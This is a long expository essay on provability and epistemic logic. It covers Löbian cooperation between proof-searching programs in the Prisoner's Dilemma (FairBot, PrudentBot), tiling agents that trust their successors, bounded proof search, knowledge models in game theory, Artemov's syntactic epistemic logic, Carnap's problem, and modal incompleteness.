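They add that the mind could not know such a machine to be consistent, because they assume that a consistent system proves only truths. This is wrong. Let F be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, F is consistent if PA is, so anyone who knows that PA is consistent can know that F is too. Yet F proves its added axiom, which nobody can know because it is false. Their reasoning does work for claims that every number has some property one can check by calculation. PA refutes any false claim of this kind, so a consistent system that includes PA proves only true ones.

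## What does a precise semantics buy in decision and game theory?

An exact interpretation of □ can settle what a program does. The clearest example comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

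Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One of his programs cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate and form an equilibrium, but it is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

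### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of source code with a search for proofs. Their programs are formulas of arithmetic, and X(Y) is the sentence "X cooperates with Y". □ means provability in Peano arithmetic (PA). CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. The other two main programs are:

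- FairBot, which cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. In symbols, FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).
- PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that X defects against DefectBot, though this proof may assume that PA is consistent. In symbols, PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could safely defect and get 3. PrudentBot's extra test prevents this.

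When FairBot plays itself, each copy cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so neither seems able to cooperate first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

### The outcomes, world by world

We can work out the answer on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each world has access to all worlds with lower numbers. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower one, so we can calculate truth values upwards from world 0.

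- FairBot against itself: let p be "FairBot cooperates with itself", so that p ↔ □p. World 0 has no accessible worlds, so □p is true there, and so is p. This makes □p and p true at world 1, and likewise at every higher world.
- FairBot against DefectBot: DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot's condition becomes □⊥, which is true only at world 0.
- PrudentBot against CooperateBot: CooperateBot always cooperates, so PrudentBot's first test succeeds at every world. The other test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is true at worlds 0 and 1 only.

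| World | FairBot against itself | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 3 and above | cooperates | defects | defects |

The value that stabilizes matches what the program actually does. This needs an argument, because none of the worlds represents the actual situation. Suppose X(Y) is true at world n and at every higher world.

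1. X(Y) depends on Y(X), which may depend on X(Y) in turn, but always inside a □. Using the fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin, Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves X(Y) equivalent to the translation of a modal formula ψ without sentence letters.
2. Let □ⁿ⊥ be ⊥ with n boxes in front. It is true exactly at the worlds below n, so ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ψ is true at every world.
3. GL is complete for finite trees. In a tree, the truth of a formula without letters depends only on the length of the longest path from a world, so the chain covers every case. GL therefore proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ψ.
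4. Theorems of GL translate into theorems of PA, so PA proves "if ¬□ⁿ⊥, then X cooperates with Y".
5. PA proves only truths. It does not prove 0=1, so it does not prove that it proves 0=1, and so on. This makes ¬□ⁿ⊥ true, so X cooperates with Y.

If X(Y) is false from world n upwards, the same argument with ¬ψ shows that X defects. The value of X(Y) always settles, because □φ is false at every world above one where φ is false, and true everywhere if φ is true at every world. The argument doesn't need Solovay's theorem, since it relies only on what PA proves, not on what it fails to prove.

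The world where the value settles also indicates how strong a theory must be to prove the outcome. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself. It cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that defection is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires the stronger assumption ¬□□⊥, that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

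PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Both bots cooperate with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, so they pass PrudentBot's extra test, which lets proofs assume that PA is consistent. The rest of the calculation is the same as for FairBot against itself. Without the consistency assumption, PrudentBot would defect against a copy of itself, because PA alone cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

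The results also bear on a dispute in decision theory. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms, where neither one's output has a causal effect on the other's. Even so, a FairBot could not gain by printing "defect" at the last moment, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. If one did, PA would have proved a falsehood. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, reject a similar argument for cooperating in the ordinary game, which assumes that both players will choose alike. They reply that a player who considers deviating cannot assume that the other will deviate too. Programs make this assumption unnecessary, because deviating means submitting a different program, and one can calculate FairBot's response to it.

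### What depends on the proof system

FairBot's cooperation with itself follows from the derivability conditions, because they yield Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also assumes that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The cooperation result doesn't need this assumption, because if the system proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, FairBot's search finds the proof, and FairBot cooperates by definition. Showing that nobody can exploit FairBot does require soundness.

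Let U be the consistent theory from earlier, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". U satisfies the derivability conditions but proves its own inconsistency. If □ means provability in U, □⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true, as at world 1 in the table. A PrudentBot that uses U therefore cooperates with CooperateBot. A FairBot that uses U still cooperates with itself, but a program that cooperates if PA proves 0=1 and defects otherwise can exploit it, because U proves that this program cooperates, although it actually defects.

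If one replaces □ with a knowledge operator K that obeys the S4 principles, even FairBot's game against itself has no definite outcome. The rule "cooperate if and only if I know that the other player cooperates" gives p ↔ Kp, where p means that FairBot cooperates. In a model with a single world, accessible from itself, this holds whether p is true or false, so the axioms allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Against DefectBot, the axioms imply that FairBot defects, because knowledge is factive and it therefore cannot know that DefectBot cooperates.

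Naming the theory still does not quite determine how an agent behaves. A variant of FairBot could ignore any proof of the sentence "this variant cooperates with itself", so it would defect against its own copy. PA proves that it defects and, being consistent, does not prove the ignored sentence. Both bots' tests therefore accept exactly the theorems of PA, but only FairBot cooperates with its copy. The construction resembles Mostowski's provability predicate, which excludes the code of 0=1.

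### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of similar agents. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most direct formalization. Suppose an agent takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe, and is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without examining each of its future actions, the agent would have to prove in T, for every action b, that "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it proves safe, so the agent would have to do all of its successor's reasoning in advance.

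This obstacle follows from the derivability conditions and exists for both PA and U. Whether the successor would actually be safe depends on the theory. Everything PA proves is true, so a successor using PA takes only safe actions, even though the agent cannot prove this in general. A successor using U might act on a false theorem.

The theory also determines which weaker successors the agent can trust. For any finite list F of its own axioms, PA proves every sentence of the form "if F proves φ, then φ". An agent using PA can therefore approve a successor that uses only F. A consistent theory with finitely many axioms cannot prove all these sentences for every finite list of its axioms, because one such list contains them all.

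The agent of Epistemic Arithmetic (EA) still faces the obstacle, even though it knows Kφ → φ for every φ. A successor is a particular program, and the agent has to reason about what that program lists. If the agent knows that the program lists only truths, it also knows a truth that the program never lists, just as Alexander's higher machines know truths that the lower ones cannot. So no successor that the agent knows to be truthful can know everything the agent does.

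### Searches that end

FairBot as defined above is impractical because it may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Critch's version, FairBot_k, limits the length of the proofs it searches for. □_kφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters.

For any particular k and φ, PA proves □_kφ → φ, because there are only finitely many strings to check, much as with a single named proof in the Logic of Proofs. Löb's theorem therefore does not carry over unchanged, or PA would prove every sentence. Critch's version concerns general statements about k. Let p(k) be a formula and f(k) a computable limit that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves □_{f(k)}p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that it proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

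The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of length:

- Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ adds a fixed number of characters.
- If φ has a proof of at most k characters, the system can prove that it does in at most E(k) characters, where the function E depends on how the system encodes proofs. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k for practical theorem provers.
- A proof that φ(k) holds for every k yields a proof for any particular k by adding roughly log k characters, the length of k in binary.

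"Fast enough" means that f(k) eventually exceeds E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. By the end of the argument, the system has a fixed-length proof covering all large k. A proof for one particular k is only slightly longer, so it falls within the limit when k is large.

If p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with itself", the theorem implies that two copies cooperate for all large enough k. One short general proof covers both copies, so they don't need an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs. Critch extends this to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a suitable proof that the other cooperates, provided each program's limit also grows with the length of its opponent's code. The programs can have different limits and code.

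The notation of the proof system now affects behaviour, because it can change how long proofs are, though not which sentences have them. If the only way to write k were to put k copies of S in front of 0, any sentence about FairBot_k would be longer than k characters. No proof of it would fit within the k-character limit, so two copies of FairBot_k would defect against each other.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a concrete proof system and check their results in the proof assistant Lean 4. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they prove that it does. They also settle an open problem about two programs with limited proof searches, DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot, which works like FairBot_k, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates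 unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

With unlimited searches, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, because those are their actions at every world in the chain from world 1 upwards. At world 0 they do the reverse. With limited searches, Duclaux and colleagues use a transposition argument, which exchanges "cooperate" and "defect" throughout and so turns each program into the other. A proof that CupodBot cooperates becomes a proof that DupocBot defects. If the two proofs have the same length, either both searches succeed or both fail. They cannot both succeed, because CupodBot would then defect despite a proof that it cooperates. So both fail, and the outcome is the same as with unlimited searches. The argument needs a proof system in which the exchange preserves proof length, and no list of modal principles can guarantee this.

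Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value, and searching all proofs up to a large limit could take too long to be practical. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a proof of concept.

### Players whose knowledge forms a partition

Game theorists usually model a player's knowledge with a partition, which divides the possible states into non-overlapping cells. The player knows whatever is true throughout the cell containing the actual state. Robert Aumann introduced this model in 1976. *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory* (Bacharach and Mongin, 1994) explains that the logic of this model is S5, which adds negative introspection (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ) to S4. Negative introspection means that players who do not know something know that they do not know it.

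Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson study a player that is a Turing machine. As Bacharach and Mongin report, the machine starts with some facts and a formal theory of arithmetic. Its knowledge is a set of propositions that a machine can list, and the set is closed under deduction and under the provability operator. Shin and Williamson identify S4 as the logic of this knowledge and prove that negative introspection fails.

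A consistent machine that describes its own knowledge by an arithmetical formula for "my theory proves φ" never knows that it does not know something, by the GL principle □◊φ → □ψ. If K is instead an operator for which the machine knows no equivalent arithmetical formula, the machine can know some of its ignorance, as Alexander's arithmetician does, but not all of it. Known factivity, K(Kφ → φ), which S4's necessitation rule provides, also requires that the machine know no such formula, for the reason Gödel gave in 1933.

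Binmore and Shin, in *Algorithmic knowledge and game theory*, ask what players know about the results of each other's reasoning. Traditional game theory assumes that rational players can reproduce their opponents' reasoning. Binmore and Shin see several difficulties with this, including that formal definitions of common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) need a set of states to begin with. When the players are programs, no player can correctly predict every opponent's move, because an opponent can run the prediction and do the opposite. FairBot avoids this problem by defecting whenever it has no proof that its opponent will cooperate, instead of trying to predict every opponent.

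### Agreement and betting without partitions

Aumann used partitions to prove that two people cannot agree to disagree. If they start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then the current ones are equal. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that this holds even for agents who may be unaware of their own ignorance, provided they satisfy factivity and positive introspection. He also assumes that everything an agent knows in a given state follows from finitely many propositions by general rules. The result therefore does not depend on negative introspection, the principle that machines violate.

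Results about betting are less robust. With partitions and shared starting probabilities, two players cannot both expect to gain from a bet if it is common knowledge that both accept it. Dekel and Gul give an example in which this fails. There are three equally likely states, a, b and c, and the first player learns nothing about which one holds. The second player knows the state at b, but can rule out only c at a, and only a at c. This player's knowledge satisfies factivity and introspection. The bet pays the second player 7 at b and costs them 5 at a or c.

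| State | States the second player considers possible | Second player's expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | 1 | −5 |
| b | b | 7 | 7 |
| c | b, c | 1 | −5 |

The first player also expects to gain 1, since (5 − 7 + 5)/3 = 1. Both accept the bet in every state, although the second player loses 1 on average. At a, the second player could reason, "If the state were b, I would know it, and I don't, so the state is a," but that requires negative introspection. John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that bets like this cannot occur in equilibrium if knowledge satisfies factivity and positive introspection and, whenever two of a player's sets of possible states overlap, one contains the other. The second player's sets {a, b} and {b, c} overlap at b, but neither contains the other.

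Players who know only what a machine can prove could therefore make bets that standard theory rules out. However, Dekel and Gul doubt that such models are useful, because the models assume that players calculate probabilities correctly and reach an equilibrium, yet overlook what they could infer from their own ignorance. They also report that dropping partitions does not affect the most basic prediction, which is that players use only strategies that survive repeated elimination of strongly dominated strategies if rationality is common knowledge. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, such players still defect.

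Dekel and Gul also question whether provability is the right notion of knowledge for decisions. A mathematician who had proved neither Fermat's last theorem nor that it was unprovable would still know that he had no proof of it. This is a good objection if K means "has proved so far", because a machine can check its memory for what it has proved. It does not apply if K means "will eventually prove", as in Carlson's structures, because no machine can always tell what it will never prove. The first meaning is the relevant one for a player who must move at a particular time, because that player acts on what it has proved so far.

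FairBot_k is such a player. When it finds no proof of at most k characters, it defects because the search failed. PA can prove that no such proof exists, since a proof can go through every string of up to k characters. Negative introspection therefore holds for □_k if longer proofs are allowed. But the proof that rules out every string may need far more than k characters, so a player limited to proofs of at most k characters may be unable to prove that it has no proof.

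## Can a list of axioms do without a semantics?

Artemov (2022) argues in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* that a list of formulas, rather than a model, should define an epistemic situation, because a description of what people know usually leaves open some questions that a model would have to settle.

In his first example, a coin lands heads up, and Alice sees it but Bob does not. Students usually draw a Kripke model with two worlds, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In this model, Bob knows that Alice knows how the coin landed, and Alice knows that Bob doesn't know how it landed. Neither claim follows from the story, since Bob may be unsure whether Alice looked.

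### Exact models

Let Γ be a consistent set of formulas about knowledge. An exact model of Γ is a Kripke model with a chosen world where the true formulas are exactly those that follow from Γ. Artemov proves that Γ has an exact model if and only if Γ is deductively complete, meaning that for every formula φ, either φ or ¬φ follows from Γ.

If Γ has an exact model, it is deductively complete, because either φ or ¬φ is true at any world. To prove the converse, Artemov uses the canonical model, whose worlds are the maximal consistent sets of formulas, meaning the consistent sets that contain φ or ¬φ for every φ. A formula is true at one of these worlds if and only if it belongs to that set. If Γ is deductively complete, its consequences form one of these worlds, which gives the exact model.

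Suppose there are two agents, with operators K₁ and K₂, and one sentence letter m. Artemov uses S5 and compares three descriptions:

- m is true. This leaves open whether agent 1 knows m.
- Both agents know m. This leaves open K₂K₁m, whether agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows m.
- m is common knowledge. This description is complete. If φ follows from it, so do K₁φ and K₂φ, because both agents know all the assumptions. If ¬φ follows, so do ¬K₁φ and ¬K₂φ, by factivity.

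Two models show that the second description is incomplete. The first has only one world, and m is true there, so K₂K₁m is true. The second has three worlds, u, v and w, and m is true only at u and v. Agent 2 cannot tell u from v, and agent 1 cannot tell v from w. Both agents know m at u, but agent 1 does not know m at v, so K₂K₁m is false at u.

The completeness theorem concerns what is true in every model of Γ, so it does not justify using one of these models to define the situation. A single model may also make true many formulas that Γ does not entail, as the one-world model does with K₂K₁m.

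Artemov accepts a single model when someone has proved that it is exact, and he gives such a proof for the muddy children puzzle. Each of n children can see whether the others have muddy foreheads but does not know about their own, and this is common knowledge. The usual model has 2ⁿ worlds, one for each way the mud could be distributed, but the length of the axioms describing the puzzle grows only as n². If the axioms do not state whether the children know about their own foreheads at the start, they have no exact model. One can still work out what happens when the father announces that exactly k children are muddy, because a child who sees k muddy foreheads must be clean and one who sees k−1 must be muddy.

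Epistemic Arithmetic (EA) neither proves nor refutes the strong mechanistic thesis, so it would be a mistake to define EA by a single structure in which that thesis happens to be true. Peano Arithmetic is incomplete too, but people don't normally conclude that arithmetical sentences lack truth conditions. Artemov's own proposal keeps truth conditions for K. He replaces a single model of the axioms Γ with the class of all their models, and in each model Kφ is true if φ is true at every accessible world.

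### Knowing the model

Artemov had already questioned that condition for knowledge in *Knowing the Model* (2016). The paper starts with a set of worlds that are maximal consistent sets of formulas, so each world already contains either Kφ or ¬Kφ for every formula φ. A world v is accessible from w if everything the agent knows at w is true at v. This does not guarantee that the agent knows at w everything that is true at all accessible worlds.

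The smallest counterexample has a single world, which contains p and ¬Kp. This world is accessible from itself, so p is true at every accessible world. In a Kripke model Kp would then be true, but here it is false.

Kripke models are exactly those of Artemov's models in which agents know everything that is true in all the worlds they consider possible. He argues that using Kripke models normally means assuming that the agents know the model. Suppose a model has only one world, and p is true in it. An agent that knows the model can conclude that p is true, but an agent that doesn't may be ignorant of p, even though the model contains no world where p is false. For example, Ann may watch a coin toss while unaware of some condition Q that holds whichever way the coin lands. Adding worlds where Q is false would wrongly represent her as wondering whether Q holds.

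Artemov also describes someone who knows the axioms of PA but not a theorem F, because nobody has found a proof of F. No consistent world contains the axioms and ¬F, so a Kripke model cannot represent this person's ignorance. But it is not clear that Artemov's models can either. Their agent knows every logical truth, and if it knows both A and "if A then B", it also knows B. Since F follows from finitely many axioms, the agent knows F, unless the formal language treats arithmetical sentences as letters with no internal structure.

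These models also explain little about knowledge, because Kφ is true at a world simply if the world contains the formula Kφ. Artemov does not want to abandon Kripke models, and he proves that each of his models results from deleting worlds from a Kripke model. In the smallest example, p is false at the deleted world.

### Meaning from rules of inference

A more radical defence of axioms is that rules of inference give symbols their meaning. On this view, understanding "and" means knowing that one may infer φ ∧ ψ from φ and ψ together, and either of them from φ ∧ ψ. The philosopher Michael Dummett applied this idea to arithmetic when he objected in 1963 that calling a consistency statement "true but unprovable" presupposes a structure of numbers that exists independently of proof. Crispin Wright replied that Dummett still needed grounds for believing the theory consistent, which Gödel's argument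 does not supply.

Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, develops Dummett's idea mathematically, using a semantics by Tor Sandqvist. It starts from a base, which is a set of rules for inferring atomic sentences, such as 1+1=2, from one another. A base supports:

- an atomic sentence, if its rules yield that sentence;
- φ ∧ ψ, if it supports both φ and ψ;
- φ → ψ, if ψ has support in every extension of the base that supports φ;
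- ∀xφ(x), if it supports φ(t) for every closed term t, such as S(0)+S(0);
- ⊥, if it supports every atomic sentence.

A theory supports φ if every base that supports its axioms also supports φ. Gheorghiu proves that PA supports "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ, and therefore supports its own consistency. PA does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem.

In outline, suppose a base supports the axioms of PA and "some number codes a PA-proof of φ", but not φ. Gheorghiu extends it to a base that is as large as possible without becoming inconsistent and that still does not support φ. In such a base, some closed term t names the number that codes the proof. PA can calculate the value of t, so t names an ordinary number, which codes an actual proof of φ. But the base supports the axioms used in this proof, and the rules of inference preserve support, so the base must also support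 φ, which is a contradiction.

The result depends on the language having finitely many basic symbols. With infinitely many new names, a term may behave like a nonstandard number, and PA then supports only what it proves.

If the extra names are left out, Gheorghiu's lemmas imply that PA supports every arithmetical truth. A largest consistent base for PA contains exactly the correct equations, and its quantifiers range over terms for ordinary numbers, so it supports exactly the sentences true of those numbers. The same holds for Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory, so the result depends very little on PA's particular axioms. The clause for ∀, which draws a conclusion from infinitely many instances, takes the place of the structure of natural numbers in the usual semantics.

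Consistent axioms can also fail this test. The earlier theory U, for example, is consistent but proves "U proves 0=1". By Gheorghiu's theorem, U also supports "if U proves 0=1, then 0=1", so it supports 0=1.

Applying this approach to EA would require a clause for Kφ, which Gheorghiu's semantics lacks. The axioms of EA alone do not fix the meaning of K, as the erasure argument showed.

### Carnap's problem

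In 1943 Carnap noticed that rules may not determine the meanings of even the ordinary connectives. Suppose every tautology is true and every other formula is false. The classical rules then never lead from truths to a falsehood, even though p and ¬p are both false.

One can exclude this interpretation by requiring the truth value of a compound formula to depend only on the values of its parts. The interpretation violates this requirement because it makes p ∨ q false and p ∨ ¬p true, although p, q and ¬p are all false. Tong and Westerståhl (*Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic*, 2022) report that philosophers disagree about whether unintended interpretations threaten the view that rules confer meaning. They also prove that the intuitionistic rules fix the meanings of their connectives in all the best-known semantics for that logic.

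Bonnay and Westerståhl (2023), in *Carnap's Problem for Modal Logic*, ask whether a modal logic forces □φ to mean "φ is true at every accessible world". They assume that the meaning of a formula is the set of worlds where it is true, and that the meaning of a compound depends only on the meanings of its parts. Classical logic then fixes the meanings of negation and conjunction, and □ must be a function from sets of worlds to sets of worlds. For each world, such a function determines which sets make □φ true there when assigned to φ as its meaning. The possible interpretations are therefore exactly the neighbourhood frames.

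Any finite neighbourhood frame that satisfies a normal modal logic has a matching accessibility relation, so it can be read as a Kripke frame. But when infinite frames are included, no modal logic holds in all Kripke frames and in no other neighbourhood frames. The only candidate is the weakest normal logic, because the logic must hold in every Kripke frame, but it also holds in some infinite neighbourhood frames that have no matching accessibility relation.

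Some stronger logics exclude those frames, including any normal logic with the axiom φ → □◊φ, which is equivalent to ◊□φ → φ. To see why, let p be true only at a world w, and let U be the set of worlds where ◊p is true.

1. By the axiom, □◊p is true at w, so U is on w's list.
2. Let X be any set on w's list, and let q be true exactly on X. Then □q is true at w.
3. Since □q is true at the only world where p is true, ◊□q is true wherever ◊p is, which means throughout U.
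4. By the second form of the axiom, q is true throughout U, so X includes U.

U is therefore the smallest set on w's list, and its members are the worlds accessible from w.

This axiom is in S5 but not in S4. According to Bonnay and Westerståhl, Tadeusz Litak proved that S5 is the weakest normal logic extending S4 that forces the Kripke reading. A machine whose knowledge includes PA can satisfy S4 but not S5, and S4 does not settle whether accessible worlds or neighbourhoods interpret the operator.

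Bonnay and Westerståhl therefore look for further constraints. For the quantifier ∀, it is enough that rearranging the objects in the domain does not change its meaning. The same requirement is too strict for □, because it allows only four accessibility relations, those on which each world can access every world, no world, only itself, or every world except itself.

Their successful constraint uses bisimulations. They count v as accessible from w if v belongs to every set on w's list, and treat whatever else the list contains as separate information. A bisimulation links worlds in two models. Linked worlds agree on the sentence letters, and any world accessible from one of them is linked to a world accessible from the other. The constraint has two parts:

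- Linked worlds satisfy the same formulas.
- If the class of permitted frames contains a neighbourhood frame, it also contains the Kripke frame with the same accessibility relation.

For any normal modal logic, the largest class of its frames that meets both conditions is the class of its Kripke frames. The proof links each world of a permitted frame to itself in the matching Kripke frame. Let X be any set that includes all worlds accessible from w, and let p be true exactly on X. Then □p is true at w in the Kripke frame, so it is also true at w in the original frame, which means that X is on w's list there.

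The proof is short because the constraints nearly assume the result. One constraint adds the Kripke frames to the class, and the other makes truth depend only on accessibility. Bonnay and Westerståhl say they aim to reverse engineer Kripke semantics, not to show that it is the true semantics of modal logic. Their theorem identifies what someone accepts by using accessible worlds, but gives no independent reason to think knowledge has this form.

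### Henkin's question as an axiom

Even when a logic has Kripke frames, those frames can validate formulas that the logic doesn't prove. *An incomplete system of modal logic* (Boolos and Sambin, 1985) studies an example, GH, which adds the axiom □(□p ↔ p) → □p to the weakest normal logic. If □ means "provable", the axiom means that any sentence provably equivalent to its own provability is provable, which answers Henkin's question.

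GL proves GH's axiom, □(□p ↔ p) → □p, since □p ↔ p implies □p → p. GH and GL also have the same frames. The formula □p → □□p is valid on all of those frames, but GH does not prove it.

The formula □p → □□p is valid on every frame that validates the GH axiom. Suppose the GH axiom is valid on a frame and □p is true at a world w. Let q be true at a world exactly if p is true there and at every world reachable from it in any number of steps. At each world accessible from w, p is true, so q is true there exactly if q is true at all the worlds accessible from it. So □(□q ↔ q) is true at w, and by the GH axiom □q is too. Then q is true at every world accessible from w, so p is true at every world two steps from w, and □□p is true at w.

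Löb's axiom follows once □p → □□p is available. Assume □(□p → p). Distribution gives □□p → □p. The new principle also gives □□(□p → p), and so □(□□p → □p). The converse, □(□p → □□p), also holds, so the GH axiom with □p in place of p yields □□p. Since □□p → □p, this gives □p. Every frame for GH is therefore a frame for GL.

### General frames

The letter q in the frame argument stands for the infinite conjunction p ∧ □p ∧ □□p ∧ …, which a single formula cannot generally express. In a Kripke frame, q can still stand for the set of worlds where every conjunct is true, because a letter can stand for any set of worlds.

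A general frame is a Kripke frame with a family of admissible sets of worlds, and propositional letters can stand only for sets in this family. The family must contain the complement of each of its sets and the union of any two. If it contains the set of worlds where φ is true, it must also contain the set where □φ is true.

One such frame shows that GH does not prove □p → □□p. It has lower worlds 0, 1, 2, … and upper worlds 0′, 1′, 2′, …. Each lower world can access the smaller lower worlds. Each upper world n′ can access all lower worlds, the upper world just below it (if there is one), itself, and all higher upper worlds. The admissible sets are the finite sets and their complements.

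Let p be false only at 0′. World 2′ cannot access 0′, so □p is true at 2′. But 2′ can access 1′, and 1′ can access 0′, so □□p is false at 2′.

The GH axiom is nevertheless valid on this frame. Suppose □(□p ↔ p) is true at n′.

- World 0 has no accessible worlds, so □p is true there, and therefore p is too. The same then holds at 1, 2 and so on, so p is true at every lower world.
- Since p is true at infinitely many worlds and stands for an admissible set, it is false at only finitely many.
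- Suppose p is false at some upper world accessible from n′, and let m′ be the highest. Then p is true at (m+1)′, so □p is true there. But (m+1)′ can access m′, where p is false, which is a contradiction.

So □p is true at n′. At a lower world, the first step alone gives the same result.

Holliday and Litak (2018), in *Complete Additivity and Modal Incompleteness*, call GH the most natural example of a one-operator logic that is incomplete for Kripke frames. They trace its incompleteness to infinite conjunctions like the one above. Switching to neighbourhood frames does not help, because there too a letter can stand for any set of worlds.

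When a logic is incomplete for Kripke frames, one can blame the frames for being too coarse or the rules of proof for being too weak. Strengthening the rules cannot solve the problem in general, since S. K. Thomason's work shows that no program can list everything that follows over Kripke frames. Kracht and Kutz consider the incompleteness of Kripke semantics a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. For provability, arithmetic can settle whether the frames or the rules are at fault. Japaridze's GLP is arithmetically complete but is not complete for any class of Kripke frames, so the fault lies with the frames. The knowledge operator K has no comparable standard unless one chooses an interpretation for it.

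Every normal modal logic is complete for some class of general frames. The usual proof takes maximal consistent sets of formulas as worlds. For each formula φ, the set of worlds that contain φ is admissible, and there are no other admissible sets. An obvious objection is that this semantics only restates the syntax, since two formulas determine the same admissible set exactly if the logic proves them equivalent.

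The objection holds for this construction, which works for every normal logic and so cannot be evidence that a particular logic describes knowledge or anything else. Lindström and Segerberg make a related distinction between giving a logic an intuitive interpretation and giving it a model-theoretic semantics. But the objection does not apply to every general frame. The frame used for GH consists of numbers, an accessibility relation and a restriction to finite sets and their complements. One can describe it without knowing which formulas GH proves, and use it to find out that GH does not prove □p → □□p.

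In *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic*, Holliday (2025) replaces worlds with partial possibilities, which need not settle every sentence. A possibility can make p ∨ q true even if only more specific possibilities make p or q true. Some logics that no class of Kripke frames characterises are characterised by possibility frames that don't restrict sentence letters to a chosen family of admissible sets. With such restrictions allowed, possibility frames characterise every consistent normal logic.

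Partial possibilities also remove the obstacle in Artemov's theorem, which relies on each world settling every formula. In the frames Holliday uses for the general result, the possibilities can be consistent sets of formulas closed under logical consequence. Then for any consistent Γ, complete or not, some possibility makes exactly the consequences of Γ true. But that possibility is the set of Γ's consequences, so it adds no information about the situation beyond what Γ gives.
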